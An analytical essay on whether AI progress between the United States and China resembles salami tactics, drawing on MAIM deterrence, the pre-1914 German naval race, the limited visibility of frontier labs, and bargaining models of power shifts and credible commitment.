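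One way to test these claims is to ask what each side has lost, and when. Suppose an American company finishes training a model on Tuesday that is far better than anything in China. On Wednesday, China has the same territory, missiles, chips and models that it had on Monday. Nobody has demanded anything from it. Its prospects may be worse, but how much worse depends on what happens next. Delaney thinks the gap in capabilities matters, rather than any particular threshold, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its own AI stays nearly as good. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, argues in a later essay that many of the advantages will take years to appear, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the goods. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also doubts that any one moment will let a country impose its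 will on everyone else.

Suppose China sabotages the model before the company finishes it. The company immediately loses months of work, and people may die if China uses missiles. Judging by what has happened so far, China is the aggressor.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so a rival that waits until it has lost something may no longer be able to resist. This is a serious reason to be afraid, and it may be a reason to act if they are right about the weapons. But it does not show that the company or its government has coerced anybody. To coerce China, the United States would have to make a demand and attach a penalty to it, and training a model does neither. It would be different if American leaders announced that they would use the model to make China submit.

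The argument also applies more broadly than seems intended. Most countries that are behind in AI would take the lead if they could. If trying to get far ahead is already aggression, both the United States and China may be guilty of it, and each has grounds for sabotaging the other.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress in AI, and that each prepare its society to withstand the dangers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Under both proposals, a state has to accept its rival's domestic growth. This is easier to recommend from the United States, which is ahead, and Mazarr does not want his country to give up a significant lead.

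### The German fleet, 1898–1914

Before the First World War, Britain faced a rival that was building up its navy on its own territory. In 1898 the German parliament passed a law providing for a fleet of 19 battleships, and two years later it doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, did not expect to match the Royal Navy. He wanted a fleet strong enough that even if Britain won a battle, it would lose too many ships to face France and Russia. Germany was building the ships in its own yards, with its own taxes, and had broken no treaty.

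Tirpitz knew his fleet would pass through what he called a "danger zone", the years when it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a British attack. He wanted German diplomacy to be quiet during those years. So he was planning around a rival's likely reaction, and nobody has shown that American officials are doing this with AI. But the programme's goal was public, because the law stated how many battleships Germany intended to have.

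He had reason to worry. In 1807 the Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen and seized neutral Denmark's fleet to keep Napoleon from taking it. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain "Copenhagen" the German fleet in port before it grew too strong. The King reportedly told him he must be mad. Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a 1905 speech that the navy would strike before the other side had read the declaration of war in the newspapers. Early in 1907, a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the German naval port of Kiel.

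He never came. Britain would have had to start a war against a country that was building battleships, as Britain was. Sinking the ships would also have left Germany with its shipyards, its army and a good reason for revenge. The law did not hold Britain back, since there was no UN Charter and states were still largely free to go to war when they chose.

Above all, Britain had an alternative. It brought battleships home from distant stations and settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, the two powers Tirpitz's plan depended on. In 1906 it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and in 1909 Parliament agreed to pay for another eight modern capital ships in a single year. When war came in 1914, over a crisis in the Balkans, Britain had 29 of these modern ships and Germany had 17. By then Germany had shifted money back to its army.

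The case shows that a state can feel deeply threatened by a rival's growth at home, talk openly about a preventive attack and still decide to outbuild the rival. It is less reassuring about AI, because Britain was ahead and had the money and shipyards to stay there, while in most accounts of MAIM the state considering sabotage is behind. And no one thought one more German battleship might suddenly make the whole Royal Navy useless, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja fear from superintelligence.

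### The case for keeping the comparison

Maass defines salami tactics in terms of gains in a "competitive arena" and doesn't mention borders. The status quo also includes the balance of power. On this reading, a powerful model trained by an American company is a kind of fait accompli, because it changes that balance without China's consent and China must either accept the change or try to undo it.

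The worked example about land strengthens this argument. In that example, the defender could tolerate losing one per cent of the land because the loss did 0.1 of harm, which was no more than the defender gained by delaying the war. Only 0.01 of that harm comes from doing without the land in the meantime. The other 0.09 comes from entering the later war with a 49 per cent chance of winning instead of 50.

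Fearon's model leaves out growth at home, but it is easy to add to the example. Suppose the rival takes no land and improves its chances in the next war by building at home. Each percentage point then harms the defender by 0.09 instead of 0.1, so the defender will tolerate a shift of about 1.1 points per period instead of 1. A defender thinking about the next war therefore has almost as much reason to resist a rival's growth at home as to resist the loss of land.

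Taken this far, though, the comparison covers too much. Better schools and new steelworks also improve a country's chances in a future war. If every such improvement is a fait accompli, then every growing country is constantly using salami tactics against its rivals, and the term no longer distinguishes those tactics from ordinary growth.

Maass's definition also requires that the rival be unable to restore its position without escalating. A government that has lost an islet has to get it back from whoever is on it, but one that has fallen behind in ships or AI can try to catch up without acting against its rival, as Britain did when it answered each German naval programme with a larger one. The comparison with territory is therefore weakest while the country that is behind can still catch up, and becomes stronger if that country runs out of chips, money or time.

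## Can a rival see the steps, and tell what they mean?

Britain could count Germany's battleships because the German navy law gave the planned total and nobody can hide a battleship for long. A government tracking a rival's AI progress has no comparable number. It can see some parts of the rival's programme fairly well and others hardly at all.

Data centres are the easiest part to see. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that developing a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the power lines that feed them. Spending is also partly visible. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, an American company, spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in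 all of 2023. And once a company releases a model, anyone can test it, including a rival's intelligence service.

Algorithms, unreleased models and the use of AI inside laboratories are much harder to observe. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps writes that developers keep their meaningful progress in datasets, private code and private computer clusters. Inspectors could count nuclear weapons because they were hardware, but code is easy to copy or conceal, and its owner can choose which parts to show.

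### What computing power reveals

Outside analysts often judge an AI programme by the computing power that goes into it, but a disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that this can mislead them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He also said that laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

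In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, one of the outsiders, writes that he had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 50,000 chips' worth of computing power, but now guesses about 25,000. He also notes that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest may well have gone over 10²⁶.

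Spending is not a much better guide. Suppose an advanced AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour to run. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about 140 million dollars, less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. The rest could have gone on serving customers, running experiments or training something much larger, and the data centres would look the same from above.

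The person who started the LessWrong discussion worried that a rival could now train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov is less sure. He thinks the newest methods cut the computing power needed to about a third, but that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, a country with very few chips could not do it at all. A country with many chips in ordinary commercial use, such as the United States or China, might be able to.

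### Inside the laboratory

Kaplan also published charts of how Anthropic's models had improved since 2023. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above the best one Anthropic has released, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Before Kaplan published the charts, a government that relied on public information could only have guessed at the unreleased models.

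He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published similar figures two weeks earlier. Both men gave their companies' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's figures. On OpenAI's scale, the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Outsiders had been using many of these models for months, but they learned only in November that the first stage of training had improved so sharply.

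A spy who had stolen the same figures a year earlier might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was barely making progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not measure the effects of that work.

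People with access only to public tests did better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Public information can reveal as much as secret information, and a rival needs both.

A company could also distort the figures on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was.

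### How large is a step?

Even a rival that could see every step would still need to judge whether a new model was a small advance or a large one. An advance on land can be measured in metres, and a metre is the same length everywhere. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale of this kind, since one more point on a test doesn't always represent the same improvement. Whether a model counts as "a big leap" or "a small increment" therefore depends heavily on which measure someone picks.

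Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow. One reason is that a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research idea is any good. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff had to read the designs to judge them, and they found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

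This matters for MAIM because its main red line is fully autonomous AI research. To know how close a rival is to that line, a government has to know how much of the rival's research AI is already doing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The published version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers.

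METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 per cent. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it. Some of the speed-up that METR credited to AI may have come from the extra computing power. An intelligence service with much less access than METR would face the same disagreement, and might have to decide on that basis whether to recommend an attack.

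The final stage, a huge fleet of AIs building their own successors, may be easier to recognise than the middle of the process, since METR was measuring something subtler. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a fleet in a rival state would clearly justify sabotage. But a government that waits for the fleet loses any warning the earlier stages might have given.

Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." The company has begun to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company. This would help a rival government a good deal if it believed the numbers.

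### Does poor visibility sink MAIM?

Jason Ross Arnold had made the general objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025). MAIM requires the United States and China to watch each other's AI programmes closely enough to know when to sabotage them, and Arnold thinks both would often misjudge this. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and attack, when the rival was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late.

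Arnold gives four reasons. Governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from algorithms and more efficient use of data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials and many leading developers said they were surprised, partly because the company had spent so much less than its American competitors. Anthropic's disclosure nearly two years later supports his point, though this time the efficient company was American.

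His second reason is speed, since a breakthrough might be over before anyone outside understood it. Third, at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, many of them at several sites, so a rival has a lot to watch. Finally, the spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who can find out how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal what it has learned, and the laboratory's government cannot tell which the agent came to do.

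Arnold fears that uncertainty will push both sides to strike early. Each knows that the other can't be certain and may attack if it believes it is falling behind. Rendall and colleagues also warn that, because nobody can count AI, two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and both may go to war thinking they have a good chance of winning. One may not even know that the other has already broken into its computers.

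Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce them. They want rivals to agree on ways to check each other's work, such as devices that confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They also doubt that events will move as fast as Arnold fears, since most projections put the time from autonomous AI research to superintelligence at months or years.

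The reply is partly right. Frightened governments will spy on each other and consider sabotage whether or not anyone has named the practice. But MAIM is also supposed to deter, which requires the builder to believe that its rival will notice a forbidden step and leave a permitted one alone. If sabotage comes more or less at random, a builder gains little by holding back. Verification would help, but governments would have to agree to it first, and MAIM has to work in the meantime.

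### When nobody can see the claim clearly

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) uses economic theory to model how a threat works when the defender can't see exactly what it is giving up. A claimant takes a share of something valuable, and the defender gets an imprecise signal of how much. For example, the defender might see a new installation on a disputed island without knowing whether it is civilian or military. The defender then either accepts the loss or starts a conflict.

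In Wolitzky's model, avoiding a conflict saves the two sides a fixed amount, and the claimant chooses how much of it to take. The claimant can take more than the whole amount, which would leave the responder worse off than if it had fought. If the responder could see perfectly, the claimant would take exactly the whole amount, and the responder would accept because it had nothing to gain by fighting. If the responder sees only an imperfect signal of what was taken, the claimant still takes the whole amount, but the responder can't always accept, because the claimant would then take more. The responder therefore fights whenever the signal looks bad enough, and sometimes the signal is misleading, so conflicts break out even though each side knows exactly what the other wants.

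In Wolitzky's numerical example, doubling the noise in the signal lowers the chance of acceptance from 70 to 38 per cent. Promising that the claim is modest doesn't help, because the claimant would say the same about a large one. The claimant does better when the responder can see the claim more clearly, because it then avoids conflicts caused by misunderstandings. On this reasoning, an American laboratory has something to gain from letting China see what it is doing, although its commercial rivals would see it too.

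If the two sides face each other repeatedly, the responder may be able to stop the claimant from taking everything, but only if both sides see the signal. They can then treat a certain level of the signal as a tripwire. If the signal passes that level and the responder does not fight, both know that deterrence has failed, and they are in permanent conflict from then on. This gives the responder a reason to fight over a claim it would otherwise let pass, and the claimant a reason to stay below the tripwire. Wolitzky quotes Schelling's explanation that the United States had to defend California during the Cold War because, if it let the Soviet Union have California, it could not make the Soviets believe that Oregon was any different.

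The tripwire stops working if only the responder sees the signal. Suppose the claimant leaves the responder a small share. The responder prefers that share to a conflict, and nobody else will know if it ignores a warning, so it accepts however bad the signal looks. The claimant expects this and takes more, until the responder has nothing left to lose by fighting. Wolitzky proves that deterrence fails in this way whenever the claimant's choices depend only on the responder's past actions, and the responder's choices depend on those actions and its latest signal. He leaves open whether more complicated strategies could do better.

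The same holds in the version he calls a model of salami tactics, where claims can grow but never shrink. If a conflict also can't be undone once it starts, one will eventually happen no matter who sees the signal.

Much of what China could learn about American laboratories would be private in this sense. If a Chinese agent inside a laboratory reports an alarming result, Beijing can't announce it without exposing the agent. Washington then can't tell whether Beijing chose to let the matter pass or never heard of it. Wolitzky suggests that a defender should commit to publishing what it knows, and mentions companies that weaken deterrence by keeping quiet about being hacked. An intelligence service would find this advice hard to follow. His model also assumes that the responder loses whatever the claimant takes, which is more clearly true of an island than of a trained AI model.

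### Disguised steps and hidden ones

States disguise their territorial slices too, so poor visibility alone does not separate AI from territory. Monroe concealed who had ordered the invasion of Florida by persuading the Spanish negotiator that General Jackson had acted on his own initiative, but Spain still knew it had lost its forts. Russian troops in Georgia moved fences at night, but this delayed discovery by only a few hours.

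A slice weakens the defender's commitment because the defender has seen the step and let it pass, and the challenger knows this. In Gieczewski's model, the challenger raises its demands because it learns something about the defender's limit from each acceptance. If the defender never knew about a step, the challenger learns nothing from the lack of a reaction.

Anthropic had a new unreleased model in August 2026, and China is not known to have responded. American officials could not conclude that China would tolerate such a model, since China may not have known it existed. Even if Chinese spies had found out, the officials would have had to know that before they could infer anything from China's inaction.

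A country that can hide its progress also has little need to make it in small steps. Challengers take land in small pieces because the defender is watching and might fight over a large one. A laboratory that nobody can see into could make one enormous advance and announce it afterwards as a fait accompli. The rival's red line would fail even though no small steps had eroded it. Better intelligence might have prevented this, but resisting every small step would not have helped, because the rival never saw any.

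The visible parts of AI are more like territory. China has watched American companies build ever larger data centres and release one improved model after another, and the Americans know this. If Beijing declared the next data centre intolerable, Washington could fairly ask why the last ten had been acceptable, much as Schelling's boy could defend standing up in the water.

Disclosure can make a hidden step visible. Kaplan published his charts to help laboratories agree on a slower pace. But since 4 December 2026 the Chinese government has been able to read about Anthropic's three unreleased models, and the American government knows this. If China does nothing about them now, American officials have more reason to think it will put up with the next model.

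## Is one country's AI gain another country's loss?

A better American model can make China richer and weaker at the same time. Suppose a laboratory in California uses such a model to design a cheap cancer drug and a better way of tracking submarines. If the laboratory publishes how to make the drug, Chinese patients live longer. The tracking method harms China even if nobody uses it, because the Chinese navy is less likely to win a war.

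A recipe is a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less of it for others. Algorithms and published research are also non-rival, and so are the files that make up a trained model once a company lets anyone download them. Chips, like land, are rival goods, since a chip in Texas can't also run in Guizhou.

Military power is relative, so one country's gain is another's loss. If the United States' chance of winning a war against China rises from 50 to 60 per cent, China's falls from 50 to 40, even if the technology behind the shift also raises incomes and life expectancy in both countries.

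Rendall and colleagues expect AI to both reduce and increase the risk of conflict. Rapid economic growth could ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, and AI could help governments monitor arms agreements. But the same growth could make a government fear that a rival is overtaking it. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) divides the AI competition into five races and separates the technology and its economic use from military power.

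In salami tactics, each slice is a gain at a rival's expense, so only the part of AI progress that shifts power between countries can count as one. For the comparison to hold, the rival government also has to care more about that shift than about the new drugs and economic growth from AI. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about when governments put power ahead of such benefits.

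### The quarrel over relative gains

In the 1980s, neoliberal institutionalists argued that international institutions help states cooperate even though no world government makes them keep their promises. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood why cooperation is hard. Governments worry about being cheated, but they also worry that a partner who keeps the agreement will gain more from it and later use that advantage against them. A government that thinks this way might turn down a deal worth 3 to itself because it is worth 5 to the other side.

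Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, showed in 1991 that worry about relative gains matters much less when there are many states. Suppose two of ten equally strong countries make a deal from which each gains 1. Both gain on the other eight without falling behind each other, so even a government that cares only about its relative position should sign. If the two were the only countries in the world, it would have no reason to. The AI race is closer to the two-country case than most economic competition is, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models.

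In the same year, Robert Powell asked why a government would care about relative gains at all. The states in his model want only to be well off, but they worry about relative gains when a rival could use a larger gain today to attack successfully later. If such an attack would be worth the losses of war, they refuse deals that would have benefited both. If war is too destructive for anyone to start, they accept the same deals.

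Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, recommends Powell's work and thinks the usual choice between absolute and relative gains "obscures more than it reveals". Dividing something always involves relative gains. His example is a dispute between China and India. If both accept the status quo, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, however much goodwill follows.

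By Powell's reasoning, China has little to fear from a one-year American lead in translation software but a good deal from a similar lead in finding submarines. However, one general-purpose model may provide both leads.

A RAND newsletter describes a study that treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a broad range of tasks, as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each have a reason to betray the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet. The United States and China could each rush towards AGI for fear that the other will gain a decisive edge, or both could decide that the dangers of rushing outweigh the advantage of being first. The temptation to rush depends on how much power the winner would gain. If the winner would gain only a few months of better products, both countries have good reason to avoid the shared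 dangers.

### When a power shift leads to war

In Fearon's 1996 model of land, the challenger grows stronger by taking territory. In 1995 he worked out what happens when one state is about to grow stronger for any reason. Schub's Harvard research poster, *Unfair Fights*, sets out the result.

State A is rising and state B is declining. In each period A proposes how to divide whatever they are arguing about, which might be land, trade or influence, and B accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything for good. A would win with probability p₁ if they fought now and p₂ if they fought in any later period. B attacks at once if

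δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

As before, δ is the weight both states give to the next period, and c is the harm a war does to B. The left side measures how much A's odds will improve, with the later odds discounted. The right side measures what B gains by delaying the war. It is the same expression that gave the largest slice a defender would accept in the simplest land case.

In that case, δ is 0.9, c is 1 and the odds start even, so p₁ is 0.5. Holding everything in dispute forever is then worth 10, and fighting now is worth 4 to B.

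If B waits, A will be stronger from the next period on and will demand as much as it can without provoking a war. B will then be no better off than if it had fought at the worse odds, which would be worth 10(1 − p₂) − 1, or 9(1 − p₂) − 0.9 when discounted. B also gets something in the current period. The formula assumes that A is as generous as it can be and lets B have everything for that one period, which is worth 1. So B waits as long as

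1 + 9(1 − p₂) − 0.9 ≥ 4

and this holds until p₂ reaches about 0.567. If A's odds were about to rise to 0.6, waiting would be worth only 3.7 and B would attack.

If A makes no concession and each side keeps half in the current period, B starts from 0.5 instead of 1 and tolerates a rise only to about 0.511. That rise of about 1.1 points matches what a defender would accept from a rival building at home, and is close to the one per cent slice in the land case.

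As in the river example, both states would do better with a lasting compromise, but A cannot commit to keeping it. As Schub stresses, this is a problem even if B does not fear for its survival, because B knows it will get a worse bargain later.

In 2006 Powell put the condition in a more general form. Let M be the amount that a state can be sure of getting by fighting, and T the total value of what the two states are dividing. Bargaining must fail if

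δM(A, next period) − M(A, now) > T − [M(A, now) + M(B, now)]

The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each state gets as much as it could have won by fighting. If A's fighting strength grows by more than this surplus in one period, nothing A can credibly offer will satisfy B.

In the example T is 10. If a war would harm A by 1 as well, each state can be sure of 4, and the surplus is 2. On Powell's condition, war is then unavoidable only if p₂ is above about 0.767. The threshold in Fearon's version is lower, at 0.567, because there A takes the whole surplus once it is strong. Powell asks whether any believable deal would keep the peace, including one in which the stronger A claims no more than it could get by fighting. If p₂ is between 0.567 and 0.767, peace therefore depends on how much of the surplus B expects the stronger A to take.

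Powell's form also covers the advantage of striking first. If a state could win with a surprise attack today but decides to talk instead, it gives its rival the chance to strike, which is itself a shift in power. If China could disable American data centres this year but not next year, waiting would weaken China even if American models stopped improving.

These thresholds depend heavily on c, so they are not forecasts of what real governments would tolerate. If a war would harm B by 5, fighting at even odds is worth nothing to B, and it will accept any shift. Nuclear war would surely do at least that much harm, so a government that follows this reasoning would attack a nuclear power only if it expected the fighting to stay limited or thought it would be destroyed anyway. Sabotage would do B less harm than war. If c were 0.1, a rival left with half would tolerate a rise of only about a tenth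 of a percentage point. But sabotage is also worth less, because it does not settle the contest for good, as war does in the model.

### What an AI leader can pay with

A state that grabs land cannot compensate the loser with the same land, because giving it back undoes the gain. An AI leader's power comes from models and chips, while its dispute with a rival may be about an island, tariffs or arms sales. The leader can make concessions on those issues for a time and keep growing stronger. In the example, such concessions raise the rival's tolerance from 0.511 to 0.567.

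The leader can also offer things that AI produces. It need not give up much to do so, since sharing a non-rival good leaves it with as much as before. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats could emphasise uses that would also benefit rivals, such as eradicating diseases. How patient this makes rivals depends on whether the leader can take the benefit back.

Suppose the leader keeps its half of what is in dispute but gives the rival access to a medical AI system. The access is worth 0.1 to the rival in every period, a tenth of the value of everything in dispute. If the system runs on the leader's computers, then once the leader is stronger, it can threaten to cut off access and demand a correspondingly larger share of everything else. A rival that foresees this counts only the first period's benefit and tolerates a rise to about 0.522.

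If the rival instead gets the same benefit in a form it can keep, such as the recipe for a drug or a copy of the model, the leader can't cut it off. The benefit is worth 0.1 in every period forever, or 1 in total, and the rival tolerates a rise to about 0.622.

| What the rival gets by staying at peace | Highest odds it will let the leader reach |
|---|---|
| Half of what is in dispute | 51.1% |
| Half, plus AI access worth 0.1 a period, which the leader can withdraw | 52.2% |
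| Everything in dispute, for one period | 56.7% |
| Half, plus an AI benefit worth 0.1 a period, which the rival keeps | 62.2% |

The calculation assumes that the rival would lose the gift by attacking now. A model that an American company has already published doesn't discourage a Chinese attack, because China keeps its copy whether or not it attacks. So the leader has to hold something back and hand it over in return for peace.

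The United States may not want to give China a copy of an AI model to keep. A model that can do medical research can probably help to design weapons as well, so the copy would narrow the gap in power between the two countries. That would itself make war less likely, but it would also reduce the American lead. Selling access through American servers would protect the lead better but reassure China less, because China would have no copy of its own.

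### Can the leader promise to behave?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals in advance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. They assume that the United States may get overwhelming power. Promising not to trample rivals is therefore different from promising not to build such AI or to keep a balance of power.

States usually show that they are serious by doing something costly. A government that mobilises its troops in a crisis spends money that a bluffing government might prefer to save. Patell and Guest explain why this works poorly here. An American government that planned to trample China would also want to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. It would have more to gain from this than a peaceful government would, so it would spend whatever the peaceful government spent and then wait.

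A better method is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise later. American leaders could stake their reputations on it by committing publicly. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them. The two researchers call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. They add a type shift problem, which is that governments change, and so do the people in them. Beijing can therefore learn little from one president's sincere promise about what the next will do with powers that nobody has ever had.

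One of their more speculative ideas is escrow, in which the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked. They think AI chips might suit this, because the United States could keep a large number in another country and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the Americans broke their word. They acknowledge that the deposit would have to be large enough to restrain an aggressive government but small enough for Congress to accept, and that a country with overwhelming power might take its chips back. Since AI might make most resources plentiful, they even suggest depositing prized historical artefacts.

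Another option is to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. China would also have to be sure that the Americans had no other system hidden. And an AI that did only civilian research might still discover something soldiers could use.

More modest steps include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Some of these steps could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

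Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States was about to gain decisive power and wanted to use it for trampling. But they expect any real government to be unsure on both points, and then a moderate increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. China might also need to rely on the assurance only until its own AI had caught up.

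But their promise covers less than Fearon's model requires. A United States that never threatened China's survival could still use its strength to demand better terms on trade or in the South China Sea, and in the model, the expectation of such demands can be enough to cause a war. The narrower promise may still prevent a nuclear war, since a country is most likely to risk one when its survival is threatened, but it would leave China exposed to a long series of smaller demands.

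*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post by a collaborator of Guest's, also calls credible commitment the single biggest way to reduce the risk of a war over AI, though a very difficult one. It suggests research on lie detection, which AI might improve enough for leaders to prove that they mean what they say. Its author is less sure about openness, because a government that learns more about a rival's AI may become more worried. Mazarr wants mutual assurance to replace threats of preventive war, which raises the same problem of making the assurances believable.

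### Bargaining over the speed

If a fast rise alarms a rival, the rising state could agree to rise more slowly. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) found it odd that most models of war had left out this option, since governments bargain over weapons and troops all the time. In 1817, for example, Britain and the United States agreed to demilitarise the Great Lakes, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of missiles.

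He then lets his two states bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war, as well as over territory. With that change, war never happens, however large or fast the coming shift in power would have been. The rising state hands over enough of its future strength that it will have no reason to break the agreement later.

The worked example shows the effect of speed. If A's odds rise from 50 to 60 per cent in one period, B attacks even if A lets it have everything in dispute in that period. If the same rise takes two periods, A can avoid war by leaving B at least 85 per cent in the first period and 80 per cent in the second. If it takes ten, at one percentage point each, A never has to make a concession and can start by taking 51 per cent. Both slower shifts avoid war, but B still ends up with 30 per cent in either case.

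A slower rise by A also protects B only if the two states bargain over how far A rises, or if B uses the extra time to catch up. Catching up is possible in AI, though not in the land model.

Chadefaux gives three reasons why such bargains may be impossible or not worth making, even when both sides know everything: third parties, domestic politics, and resources that are hard to trade for one another. Each has a counterpart in AI. If American companies slowed down to reassure China, a company in a third country might catch up. Investors who have paid for data centres would object. And governments couldn't easily trade AI capability for missiles, because it doesn't come in uniform units.

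His basic model also treats power and benefits as separate, on the grounds that a cannon does not make its owner's life better. A government that gives up cannons loses only the ability to fight, but one that gives up a more capable AI model also loses the medicine, software and tax revenue it would have brought. That government has to be much more worried about war before slowing down looks worthwhile. The two governments would also need a way to check each other's pace, and METR could not measure Anthropic's with confidence even from inside the company.

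A concession can also fail because it concerns the wrong kind of power. On 30 July 1914, as Chadefaux mentions, the French prime minister ordered his troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but war came within days. German leaders were worried about how strong Russia would be in a few years, and the French withdrawal did not affect Russia's future strength.

### What would tempt a government to attack

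The most direct study of these pressures in AI is by Burdette and Demelash. It appeared as a working paper in May 2025 and later as a RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what governments would do if they thought AGI was coming, leaving aside whether it is technically possible. They argue that a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and thinks force could prevent its decline without unacceptable consequences.

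Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes a framework's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

Fearon's formula covers three of these. The shift is the change from p₁ to p₂, the cost is c, and the excessive demands are those the formula assumes A will make. It leaves out how well an attack would work, because in Fearon's model the winner of a war never has to fight again. Bombing a data centre would be far less final. If the owner could rebuild it in a year, or train its AI elsewhere, the attacker would have risked a war for a short delay.

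Burdette and Demelash applied the framework to three scenarios and think war is unlikely overall. They consider it most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Patell and Guest place this study at the low end of opinion on how likely preventive war is, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

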